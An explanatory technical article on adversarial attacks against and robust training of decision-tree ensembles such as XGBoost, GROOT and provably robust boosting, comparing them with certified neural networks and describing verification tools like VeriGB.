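Suppose a tree changes its answer when the first feature reaches 0.5, and the input is (0.3, 0.3). The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.283 in the direction (1, 1), 0.224 in the direction (1, 0.5) and 0.2 in the direction (1, 0). The tree's score is flat on both sides of the threshold, but the distance g falls smoothly as the direction turns towards (1, 0), so the attacker can minimise it with ordinary optimisation.

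To measure g in a new direction, the attacker steps outwards until the label changes, then keeps halving the interval that contains the boundary. To improve the direction, the attacker adds a small random vector βu to it, measures g again and estimates the slope as

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β · u.

Cheng and colleagues average 20 of these estimates, turn the direction downhill and repeat. Every measurement takes several queries, so one attack takes thousands.

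They tried the attack on two MNIST digit classifiers, a convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy and boosted trees with 98.1% accuracy. The trees were built with LightGBM, a system similar to XGBoost. The attack fooled the trees with an average ℓ2 change of 0.55, using about 32,000 queries per image. Fooling the network took an average change of 1.01 and about 126,000 queries per image. A strong white-box attack fooled the network with an average change of 0.99, which is only slightly smaller.

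This comparison is fairer than most because both models were tested with the same attack, which needed about half as large a change to fool the trees as to fool the network. The remaining error probably makes the trees look more robust than they are, since the label-only attack came within 2% of the white-box one on the network but can find changes well above the minimum on trees. On the five datasets where Chen and colleagues ran both methods on standard XGBoost models, the label-only averages were between 1.07 and 2.6 times the exact ones. The ratio was highest for the digits 2 and 6, with 0.168 against 0.064. Zhang and colleagues later found an exact average of 0.014 for a ten-digit XGBoost model, which suggests that 0.072 is also far too high.

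Later label-only attacks use fewer queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) needs only one query to check whether a small change in search direction brings the boundary closer, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search further.

### Why these averages are not robust accuracies

Average distance can rank models differently from robust accuracy because it does not measure how many inputs stay correctly classified under a given perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues also attacked only correctly classified inputs, so the averages exclude the rest, which on HIGGS is 24% of the test data. A defence that makes more mistakes but protects the remaining inputs better can raise the average distance while lowering robust accuracy at small budgets, so the distances are best read alongside the accuracies.

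### How a standard tree chooses a split

At each node, training goes through the features and possible thresholds and gives every candidate split a score. Older tree methods use information gain, which measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the label. XGBoost uses the estimated reduction in training loss:

S = ½[G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ.

G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's current output, taken over the examples at the node. The subscripts L and R mark the sums for the examples that go left and right. The constant λ penalizes large leaf values, and γ is the penalty for adding a leaf.

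Feature values affect this formula's score only by determining which side of the threshold each example falls on. A threshold halfway between examples at 0.50 and 0.52 gets the same score as one halfway between examples at 0.1 and 0.9 if both splits group the examples identically. To move one of these examples across the threshold, an attacker must change its feature value by just over 0.01 in the first case and just over 0.4 in the second.

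In Chen and colleagues' ten-point example, a split on the second feature has an accuracy of 0.8, but an attacker can push all ten points across its threshold. A split on the first feature has an accuracy of 0.7, and no point is close enough to the threshold to be pushed across, so its accuracy stays at 0.7 under attack.

A made-up example shows why ordinary training selects the fragile split. Suppose there are five points of each class, the model gives every point a probability of 50%, λ = 1 and γ = 0. With the usual logistic loss, the first derivative is ½ for a point of class 0 and −½ for a point of class 1, and the second derivative is ¼ for both.

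If the 0.8 split sends four points of class 0 and one of class 1 to the left, then G_L = 1.5, H_L = 1.25 and the score is 1. If the 0.7 split sends three points of class 0 and one of class 1 to the left, the score is 0.45. Training picks the split with the higher score, which produces a tree with a robust accuracy of 0.

### Scoring the worst case

Chen and colleagues score each split after an attacker has done as much damage to it as possible. The robust score of feature j and threshold η is

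RS(j, η) = min S(j, η, I′),

where the minimum is over every dataset I′ that the attacker can produce by moving each example at the node by up to ε in ℓ∞. Training then picks the feature and threshold with the highest RS, which makes the whole problem a max-min one.

A split compares one feature j with a threshold η, so changes to other features do not affect it. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, only examples whose value of feature j lies between η − ε and η + ε can switch sides. Chen and colleagues call these examples the ambiguity set. The attacker assigns each of them to the left or the right to make the split's score as low as possible.

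If the set has 100 examples, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, about 10³⁰, and the problem is NP-hard in general. Training would also have to solve it for every candidate split. The HIGGS training set has 10.5 million examples and 28 features, so the first node alone has up to 294 million candidate splits.

Chen and colleagues found a faster method for single trees that use information gain. A split carries no information if it sends the same share of each class to the left, so their algorithm searches for the assignment of examples that brings the two shares closest. The search takes time proportional to the number of examples for each candidate split, which is still too slow for boosting on large datasets.

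Inside XGBoost they therefore calculate the score for only four assignments and take the lowest:

- Every example stays where it is.
- The whole ambiguity set goes left.
- The whole ambiguity set goes right.
- The examples in the set swap sides.

In the ten-point example, sending all the points to one side reduces the fragile split's score from 1 to 0. The other split has an empty ambiguity set and keeps its score of 0.45, so robust training selects it.

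The worst case may not be among the four. Suppose four examples of class 0 are safely to the left of the threshold, four of class 1 are safely to the right, and another four of each class are just to the left. With the same settings as before, all four cases give a score of 1.5. But if an attacker moves only the nearby examples of class 0 to the right, each side has four examples of each class, and the score falls to 0. The approximation can overrate a split in this way, but it never underrates one.

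### Gains and costs

For each dataset, Chen and colleagues trained a standard and a robust XGBoost model with the same number of trees. Each arrow in the table points from the standard model to the robust one.

| Dataset | Training ε | Test accuracy | Average ℓ∞ change, label-only attack | Average ℓ∞ change, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.3 | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 | – |
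| MNIST, 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.168 → 0.406 | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.3% → 90.3% | 0.049 → 0.156 | – |
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.215 → 0.411 | 0.201 → 0.406 |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.060 → 0.139 | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| webspam | 0.05 | 99.2% → 98.3% | 0.024 → 0.049 | – |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% → 70.9% | 0.014 → 0.022 | – |
| Sensorless | 0.05 | 99.7% → 98.7% | 0.023 → 0.035 | – |
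| covtype | 0.2 | 87.7% → 84.7% | 0.061 → 0.081 | – |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.053 → 0.062 | 0.034 → 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.047 → 0.054 | 0.031 → 0.037 |

The average distance rose on every dataset, but the effect on accuracy varied widely. On ten-digit MNIST the distance rose fivefold, to 95 grey levels, with no loss of accuracy. On cod-rna the label-only distance rose by 0.009, while the error rate more than tripled, from 3.5% to 12%. On HIGGS the distance rose by 0.008 and accuracy fell by five percentage points.

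On all five datasets measured both ways, the proportional gain from robust training was larger under the exact search than under the label-only attack. For the digits 2 and 6, it was 4.9-fold instead of 2.4-fold, because the label-only attack had overestimated the standard model's distance the most on that dataset.

Adding trees recovers some of the lost accuracy but loses some of the robustness. On covtype, 20 robust trees had an accuracy of 77.5% and an average distance of 0.125, while 200 had 89.4% and 0.073. At similar accuracy, robust training gave a modest gain in distance. The robust model with 140 trees reached 87.5% and 0.077, against 87.7% and 0.061 for the standard model with 80 trees. On HIGGS, even 500 robust trees reached an accuracy of only 71.8%.

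Robust training for ℓ∞ also improved robustness in ℓ1 and ℓ2. For the digits 2 and 6, the exact ℓ2 average rose from 0.182 to 0.781. Adversarial boosting had reduced robustness on this task in every norm except ℓ0. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the altered images were added only after the first trees had been built, and those trees stayed in the ensemble as weak points. Their method uses the robust score from the first split. Shallower trees could not replace robust training, since standard MNIST models were much less robust than robustly trained ones at every depth they tried.

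They also tested random forests on three of the datasets. Robust training raised the forest's exact distance for the digits 2 and 6 from 0.121 to 0.341. Standard forests were harder to fool than standard boosted trees on all three datasets, but on 2s and 6s the forest was less accurate, at 98.3% against 99.8%.

### Why the digits gained most

A likely reason is that most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Thresholds of 0.02 and 0.5 on such a pixel divide the training images in almost the same way, so their ordinary scores are nearly equal. Their robust scores differ because, at ε = 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 puts only images with values between 0.2 and 0.8 in the ambiguity set, whereas a threshold of 0.02 puts all the nearly black ones there. Neighbouring pixels also carry much of the same information, so training can skip a pixel that has no safe threshold.

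Tabular datasets often lack both advantages. The cod-rna dataset, for example, has only eight features. If two classes differ by a small shift in a continuous measurement, every useful threshold has many examples close to it, so robust training must either avoid those splits or leave the tree vulnerable to small perturbations.

Comparing the distances with the training budget ε supports the same conclusion. The robust model's average distance exceeded ε on the three image datasets but fell short of it on every tabular dataset except breast-cancer.

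In *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) compared Chen and colleagues' robust XGBoost with ordinary random forests on 18 two-class datasets. Their results are a useful check because they measured accuracy under attack at a fixed ε and included colour photographs. The values of ε below have been converted to a feature scale of 0 to 1.

| Data | ε | Ordinary random forest under attack | Robust XGBoost under attack |
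|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | 0.2 | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 0.2 | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 7 and 9 | 0.1 | 13.6% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, classes 0 and 5 | 0.05 | 30.2% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, classes 4 and 8 | 0.05 | 29.6% | 27.1% |
| Spam | 0.025 | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Wine | 0.025 | 9.1% | 10.7% |

Robust XGBoost did very well on the images of digits and clothing but no better than an ordinary forest on the CIFAR-10 photographs, so its advantage does not extend to images in general. This pattern is consistent with an explanation based on black-and-white pixels, since photographs contain a full range of intermediate values. Part of the difference may come from comparing boosting with forests. The ordinary forest did better on four of the 18 datasets.

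### GROOT

In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) replaced the search for the worst assignment with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, scores splits by Gini impurity, which is 1 − p₀² − p₁² for a group with shares p₀ and p₁ of the two classes. Impurity is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The attacker tries to maximize the average impurity of the two sides of the split.

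GROOT can assume that only one class attacks, because a spammer wants to look legitimate but an ordinary sender does not want to look like a spammer. Let L₀ and R₀ be the numbers of legitimate examples on the left and right. L₁ and R₁ are the numbers of malicious examples that cannot change sides, and I₁ is the number that can. The attacker does most damage by placing

x = (L₀R₁ + L₀I₁ − L₁R₀)/(L₀ + R₀)

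of the movable examples on the left, rounded to a whole number and kept between 0 and I₁.

For example, suppose the left side has six legitimate messages and three fixed spam messages, the right side has four legitimate and three fixed spam, and four other spam messages can move. The formula gives x = (18 + 24 − 12)/10 = 3, so three of the movable messages go left and one goes right. The left side then has six messages of each kind and the right side has four of each, which makes the split useless. The calculation takes the same time however many messages can move.

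GROOT also tries more thresholds. If a training example has the value 3.3 and an attacker can move it by 0.2, the algorithm considers splits at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the set of examples that can be moved across the split changes at 3.1 and 3.5. The user can set a separate limit on how far each feature can move, or allow a feature only to increase. Another setting, ρ, is the fraction of malicious examples that attackers will modify, and lowering it gives up some robustness for ordinary accuracy.

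Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets and attacked them at ε = 0.1. For each test example, they checked whether the attack could move it to any leaf with the wrong label, which gives the exact robust accuracy of a single tree. They rejected average distance as a measure because it assumes that an attacker can change every feature freely and with equal ease.

Standard trees averaged 56% accuracy under attack. Trees trained with Chen and colleagues' four-case rule averaged 75%, and GROOT trees 77%. TREANT, a more flexible method that Calzavara and colleagues published in 2020, also averaged 77%. On spambase, the standard tree scored 34.0%, the four-case rule 84.3% and GROOT 87.4%. On two small datasets that were about equally easy to predict and had widely separated values, robust training did not improve on a standard tree.

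The formula thus improved only slightly on the four-case rule and was about as fast. TREANT took about a hundred times as long on average. In the 2021 conference version of their paper, Vos and Verwer extended GROOT to random forests and reported training times of seconds to minutes, compared with hours for earlier methods.

### No guarantee for the finished model

The four-case rule and GROOT both evaluate one split at a time, and a series of well-chosen splits does not always make a robust tree. An attacker can push an example near a threshold to either side, but training passes the example down only one side. Later splits on the other side are chosen without that example, so the attacker may be able to move it to a leaf there with the wrong label.

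The scores also understate the damage an attack does. In the ten-point example, swapping all the points across the fragile threshold leaves the score at 1, because the calculation refits the leaves to the swapped points. A tree in use keeps its old labels and would get eight of the ten points wrong.

Guo and colleagues proved that, in general, minimising the worst-case Gini impurity minimises only a lower bound on the tree's worst-case squared error, and the error itself can be much higher. They also found that further splits during training sometimes increased the error under attack, for instance on one pair of Fashion-MNIST classes.

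Boosting has another weakness, because XGBoost computes the derivatives in its score from the earlier trees' outputs on the unaltered example, and an attacker who moves the example changes those outputs too. In Guo and colleagues' tests on the 18 datasets, Chen and colleagues' approach averaged 67.0% accuracy under attack in forests and 55.0% in XGBoost, and this weakness may be one reason for the difference. GROOT forests averaged 74.9%.

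A model can also have high accuracy under attack simply because it gives every input the same label, which no perturbation can change. On the wine data, GROOT forests had 63.3% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of only 0.08 percentage points over 25 runs. So little variation suggests that they gave nearly every wine the same label.

### What robust training costs

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed these methods on six datasets, using at most 10,000 examples from each. For each dataset, they searched for the ε at which a standard random forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy. This ranged from 0.00015 for credit-card and payment fraud to 0.06 for German credit data. They tuned every method for both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, repeated each experiment seven times and checked the results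 with the exact program.

The table gives median accuracy before and after the attack for three of the datasets, and each method's range of median training times across all the datasets it completed.

| Model | Fraud | Malware | Ionosphere | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random forest | 77% → 10% | 58% → 41% | 92% → 83% | 0.04 to 0.62 |
| Standard boosted trees | 76% → 3% | 56% → 45% | 85% → 80% | 0.10 to 2.2 |
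| Forest with the four-case rule | 76% → 73% | 60% → 57% | 94% → 88% | 0.15 to 4.1 |
| XGBoost with the four-case rule | 74% → 41% | 59% → 46% | 91% → 80% | 0.24 to 14 |
| GROOT forest | 77% → 76% | 59% → 58% | 94% → 92% | 0.40 to 3.2 |
| TREANT forest | – | – | 91% → 88% | 539 to 2,905 |

Forests that used GROOT or the four-case rule gave the best results for their training time. They usually took several times as long to train as a standard forest, but still only a few seconds. TREANT ran out of time on the three larger datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting method with robustness guarantees, from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, matched or beat GROOT on most datasets but took between 11 and 2,823 seconds to train.

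Gerlach and colleagues chose ε so that a standard forest would lose a tenth of its accuracy, but on the fraud dataset the forest in this experiment lost almost nine-tenths. The forests they used to set ε must have been far more robust than the ones they tuned afterwards, so the size of the gain on this dataset depends heavily on the tuning.

They concluded that the four-case rule had not made XGBoost more robust, and could not explain why. Yet their medians show some improvement over standard boosted trees on five of the six datasets. The improvement was large only for fraud, where the robust model still lost almost half its accuracy. On German credit, wine and census data, standard forests tuned for robustness did about as well as the robustly trained ones, so special training may be unnecessary for some tabular datasets at such small budgets.

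Verifying a model often took longer than training it. The exact program took 10 to 100 times as long to verify forests trained with GROOT or the four-case rule as it took to train them. Verification time grew steeply with the number and depth of the trees, and boosted trees were roughly ten times faster to verify than most forests. Gerlach and colleagues had to verify every candidate model while tuning, so fast training alone did not make the whole process fast.

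## Boosted trees with proven robustness, beside certified neural networks

The four-case rule and GROOT account for an attacker when choosing each split, but neither proves anything about the finished ensemble. Andriushchenko and Hein's 2019 boosting method minimises an upper bound on the damage an ℓ∞ attacker can do to the whole ensemble, and the same bound provides robustness certificates for new inputs. They report robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

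### The exact worst case for stumps

A stump is a tree with one split, so its output depends on a single feature. The score of an ensemble of stumps is therefore a sum of separate functions F₁, F₂ and so on, one per feature. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move each feature by up to ε whatever happens to the others. The lowest score the attacker can reach is then

min F(x + δ) = Σₖ min Fₖ(xₖ + δₖ), with |δₖ| ≤ ε for every feature k.

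Each minimum on the right involves one feature and is easy to find. Minimizing over each feature separately does not work for ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, because changing one feature leaves less of the shared budget for the others.

Take an ensemble of three stumps on two features:

- The first adds 1.0 if feature 1 is at or above 0.50, and −1.0 if it is below.
- The second adds 0.6 if feature 1 is at or above 0.40, and −0.6 if it is below.
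- The third adds 0.5 if feature 2 is at or above 0.30, and −0.5 if it is below.

The point (0.55, 0.60) scores 2.1, and its correct label is the positive one.

| ε | Range of feature 1 | Lowest sum from feature 1 | Range of feature 2 | Lowest sum from feature 2 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.65 | −0.4 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 to 0.75 | −1.6 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.5 | −1.1 |

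At ε = 0.1, the worst-case score is still positive, which certifies the point. At ε = 0.2, the attacker can push feature 1 below both of its thresholds and flip the label, so the point cannot be certified.

The same calculation gives the minimal perturbation. The worst score can change only when the budget reaches another threshold, here 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30. Checking these in order shows the label first flips at a perturbation just over 0.15.

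The lowest sum for a feature can fall inside its range rather than at an end. Suppose a fourth stump adds −0.8 if feature 1 is at or above 0.45, and 0.8 if it is below. At ε = 0.2, moving feature 1 all the way down to 0.35 gives a total score of −0.3, but stopping at 0.47 gives −0.7. The algorithm therefore sorts the thresholds within reach and checks every interval between them. For T stumps, this takes time proportional to T log T. Checking all 1,990 test images of the digits 2 and 6 on an ensemble of 83 stumps took 48 milliseconds, compared with 14.5 seconds for a general-purpose solver.

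### A bound for deeper trees

In a deeper tree, the leaf an input reaches depends on several features, and different trees test the same features, so the problem no longer splits by feature. Andriushchenko and Hein split it by tree instead. For each tree, they find the worst leaf the attacker can reach within the budget, then add up the values of these leaves. The true worst score cannot be lower than this sum, so the input is certified if the sum is positive.

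A negative sum does not settle whether the input is robust, because the worst leaves of two trees may require incompatible changes to the input. Suppose one tree outputs 1 if a feature is at least 0.45 and −0.5 otherwise, and another outputs 1 if the same feature is below 0.55 and −0.5 otherwise. An input at 0.50 scores 2. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can make either tree output −0.5 but not both at once, so the true worst score is 0.5. The bound adds the two worst leaves and gives −1, so it fails to certify the input even though the input is robust.

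Training puts the bound into an exponential loss, which is e^(−score) for an example with a positive label. The point in the stump example has an ordinary loss of e^(−2.1), or 0.12, but its worst-case loss at ε = 0.1 is e^(−0.1), or 0.90. It therefore has more than seven times the weight in training the next tree that it would have in ordinary boosting. XGBoost with the four-case rule does not make this correction.

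To score a candidate split, the algorithm assumes that the attacker sends every example within ε of the threshold to whichever side gives that example the higher loss. It then finds the leaf values that minimise the total worst-case loss. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. When the algorithm splits the two sides further, it includes each of these movable examples on both sides, unlike the four-case rule and GROOT.

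Finally, the algorithm prunes the tree to make sure adding it lowers the bound on the training loss. The guarantee applies to the training data, so robustness on new inputs still has to be measured. The method is also slower than XGBoost on large data sets. Its training time can grow with the square of the number of examples, while XGBoost's grows only slightly faster than linearly.

### Results on two-class data

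Andriushchenko and Hein compared four ways of training boosted trees of depth 4. One was adversarial training, in which half of each round's training data were altered examples. A quick random search made these by trying changes to many features at once and keeping those that lowered the score. The table shows the test error before and after the worst possible attack, which an exact solver found.

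| Data | ε | Standard | Adversarial training | Four-case rule | Minimising the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% → 81.0% | 0.0% → 27.0% | 0.7% → 13.1% | 0.7% → 6.6% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% → 55.2% | 26.6% → 46.8% | 22.1% → 40.3% | 27.3% → 35.7% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 3.4% → 37.6% | 10.9% → 24.8% | 10.2% → 24.2% | 6.9% → 21.3% |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% → 89.6% | 2.3% → 15.1% | 0.5% → 6.9% | 0.7% → 3.8% |
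| Speed-limit signs, 30 and 70 | 8/255 | 14.2% → 31.4% | 16.2% → 26.7% | 11.5% → 28.8% | 13.8% → 20.9% |

Their method had the lowest robust error on all eight data sets they tried, including these five. It sometimes reduced ordinary accuracy, as on diabetes and cod-rna. For those two, they used a much smaller ε than Chen and colleagues' 0.2 because they wanted robust models to remain about as accurate as standard ones.

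For boosted trees, adversarial training did worse than minimising the bound, whereas for neural networks it usually gives better accuracy than training for certificates, both with and without an attack. Andriushchenko and Hein attribute the difference to how tight their bound is. On the eight two-class data sets, the bound on the robust error of their own trees was at most half a percentage point above the exact value.

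The models' thresholds support the idea that digits gain so much because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. In the standard model for the digits 2 and 6, almost all thresholds were close to 0 or 1, whereas in the robust model almost all were between 0.3 and 0.7. Adversarial training moved many thresholds into this range but left others near 0 and 1.

These certificates apply only to the stated norm. On the traffic signs, the boosted trees relied on a few informative pixels. Andriushchenko and Hein warn that shifting the signs by several pixels would ruin the models' performance, even though the signs would still mean the same thing.

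### Trees and certified networks in 2019

To compare their method with neural networks, they trained trees on the full ten-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the results with published ones for convolutional networks that the groups of Wong and Kolter, Xiao, Croce, Dvijotham and Gowal had trained for certification in 2018 and 2019. A network's robust error is usually known only as a range, with a lower bound from an attack and an upper bound from the certificates.

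| Data and ε | Model | Clean test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| | Network, Wong and Kolter's group | 13.5% | 26.2% to 26.9% |
| | Network, Xiao's group | 2.7% | 8.0% to 19.3% |
| | Network, Gowal's group | 1.7% | 6.1% to 8.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Boosted trees | 14.2% | 23.2% |
| | Network, Wong and Kolter | 21.7% | 31.6% to 34.5% |
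| | Network, Croce's group | 14.5% | 26.6% to 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boosted trees | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| | Network, Xiao's group | 59.6% | 73.2% to 79.7% |
| | Network, Wong and Kolter's group | 71.3% | at most 78.2% |
| | Network, Dvijotham's group | 59.4% | 67.7% to 70.8% |
| | Network, Gowal's group | 50.5% | 65.2% to 68.0% |

The trees had the lowest proven error on Fashion-MNIST, the second lowest on MNIST, behind Gowal's network, and the third lowest on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the trees had a better guarantee than Xiao's network, but the network's true robust error could have been as low as 8.0%, so the comparison depends on which figure one uses.

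The trees' MNIST and Fashion-MNIST figures come from the exact solver, which ran for 5.5 days on MNIST and 3.3 days on Fashion-MNIST. The fast bound took under five seconds on each and gave certified errors of 15.8% and 25.9%. These are still lower than the certified errors of every network in the table except Gowal's, so the ranking on these two data sets does not depend on the slow solver.

A model for classifying all ten digits, released by Chen and colleagues and also tested with the solver, had a robust error of 31.2% at ε = 0.3 but a clean error of only 2.0%. Depth may explain part of the gap between that model and the new trees, since its trees had a depth of 8 and the new ones could reach 30.

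On CIFAR-10, even the best of these certified networks misclassified half of the unaltered photographs. Andriushchenko and Hein thought the results were close because training networks to be certifiable against large perturbations constrained them so heavily that they did only about as well as trees that look at single pixel values. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that certified networks were weak in 2019 than that trees are good at classifying photographs.

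### Robust networks in 2025 and 2026

Certified networks have improved since then, but mostly by small steps. Many methods rely on interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker can give it, then computes the range of every unit's output, layer by layer. Like the bound for trees, it ignores conflicts between the values it combines. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and two units both copy it, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In a network, such errors grow from one layer to the next.

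*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combined these intervals with guidance from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. A "student" network learned to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals, while keeping its intervals tight. This produced the best certified accuracy among networks built from standard ReLU units, which output max(0, z).

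*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 98 CIFAR-10 networks published from 2018 to 2024 and trained to resist attacks. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, measured their robustness.

| Data and ε | Model | Clean test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boosted trees, 2019 | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| | Certified student network, 2026 | 1.2% | at most 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boosted trees, 2019 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
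| | Certified student network, 2026 | 46.3% | at most 64.2% |
| | SortNet, a certified network of a special design | 45.2% | at most 59.6% |
| | Most robust adversarially trained network | 6.4% | at least 24.7% |

On MNIST, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that well-tuned interval-based methods reach very similar results at this ε, which suggests they have reached a performance limit. SortNet does better on CIFAR-10 because its design limits how much a change in the input can affect its output. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this kind the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

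Networks without certificates have changed the most since 2019. The most robust one in Bunzel's collection classified 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 75.3% under attack. All 98 networks averaged 87.5% and 53.4%. Making them robust still lowered their accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

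A stronger attack could lower the 75.3%, and current tools may be unable to prove much about such a network. On MNIST, Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teacher classified 93.8% of images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, but their verifier could not certify it on any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit. The certified student was slightly more accurate under the same attack, at 94.6%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the teacher was more accurate, at 42.0% compared with 36.7% for the student.

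The 2019 trees are thus no longer competitive with robust networks on these image benchmarks, particularly on photographs. Andriushchenko and Hein said their method was mainly meant for tabular data, and that they used images because there were no established tabular benchmarks for certified networks.

### Verifying an ensemble with a logic solver

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) presents VeriGB, a tool for checking a model that a company already uses rather than training a new one. VeriGB translates the ensemble and the attacker's limits into a logical formula that describes a successful attack, then passes the formula to a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they are an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the model is robust on the input being checked.

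The single tree from the toy mail filter shows the translation. Let w be the tree's output, with 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate. Each leaf becomes a statement that joins the tests on its path to its output:

- prize < 2 and w = −1
- prize ≥ 2 and meeting < 2 and w = 1
- prize ≥ 2 and meeting ≥ 2 and w = −1

The tree is equivalent to the claim that one of these three statements holds. For an ensemble, a claim of this kind must hold for every tree at once, and an added equation sets the total score equal to the sum of the trees' outputs.

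Suppose the spam message has counts (3, 1) and the attacker can change each count by at most 1. The formula also requires that "prize" lies between 2 and 4, that "meeting" lies between 0 and 2, and that w = −1. VeriGB drops the first leaf before the search starts, because "prize" cannot fall below 2. The solver can satisfy the rest of the formula with the counts (3, 2), which are an adversarial example. For a model with ten classes, VeriGB runs nine searches in parallel, one for each wrong label.

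Einziger and colleagues tested boosted trees on 200 MNIST training images, 20 per digit, with a limit of ten minutes per image. The table shows the results for an attacker who could change each pixel by one grey level out of 255, an ε of about 0.004.

| Size of model | Accuracy | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trees of depth 3 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
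| 100 trees of depth 3 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 50 trees of depth 8 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 100 trees of depth 8 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 100 trees of depth 10 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

An invisible change of one grey level was enough to flip the label of at least a quarter of the images for every model in the table. The solver found the fewest adversarial examples for the most accurate model, but this doesn't show that the model is the safest, because the solver timed out on 60% of the images and the true robust share could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. Timeouts were rarer on German traffic signs, at 1% even for large models, and the solver proved 78% to 88% of those images robust. In one failure, a model read an "80" speed-limit sign as "30" after changes of at most three levels per colour value.

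A model's confidence was a poor predictor of its robustness. One model was 95% confident that an image showed a 1, but after changes of at most three grey levels, it was 90% confident that the image showed a 7.

Einziger and colleagues also found that shallower trees were more robust at similar accuracy. With 100 trees of depth 4, VeriGB proved 53% of the images robust, compared with 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20. The number of trees also differed, so the test does not isolate the effect of depth. Deeper trees need not be less robust when training accounts for the attacker. The robust error of Andriushchenko and Hein's models on ten-digit MNIST kept falling as they increased the depth to 30.

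### Ensembles built to be easy to verify

Robustness verification is NP-complete for general tree ensembles because attacks on different trees can interfere with each other. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) avoids this interference by restricting the trees' thresholds. In a "large-spread" ensemble, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2ε apart. An input can then be within ε of at most one of them, so an attacker can use each feature against only one tree.

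The pair of trees with thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55 breaks this rule at ε = 0.1, because the thresholds are only 0.1 apart. This conflict made the bound for that pair too pessimistic. Without such conflicts, the attacker can reach the worst leaf of every tree at the same time, so adding up the worst leaves gives the exact worst score, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

This speed is guaranteed only for ℓ∞. In ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, the attacker has to divide one budget among the trees, and Calzavara and colleagues proved that verification remains NP-hard. The problem resembles packing a knapsack, since each attack on a tree uses part of the budget and lowers the score by some amount. Suppose an input scores 1.0 and the attacker can change four features. Attacking one tree takes three features and lowers the score by 0.95. Attacking two other trees takes two features each and lowers it by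 0.6 and 0.5. Choosing the most damaging attack first leaves the score at 0.05, while the other two together bring it to −0.1.

A standard knapsack method can solve such cases exactly by building a table of the largest possible gain for every budget up to the limit. This is fast when the budget is a small whole number, as it usually is for ℓ0. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the method first converts distances to whole numbers. If it has to round them, it rounds in the attacker's favour, so it may flag a robust input as vulnerable but never misses an attack.

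Calzavara and colleagues trained these ensembles by modifying LightGBM so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those in earlier trees. They tested it on MNIST digits 2 and 6, two classes of Fashion-MNIST, and webspam. Under ℓ∞ budgets, accuracy matched that of standard boosted trees to the nearest percentage point. Under ℓ0 and ℓ1 budgets, it fell by at most three points, from 99% to 96% on webspam. The ℓ0 condition is especially strict because an attacker can move a feature any distance, so no two trees may use the same feature.

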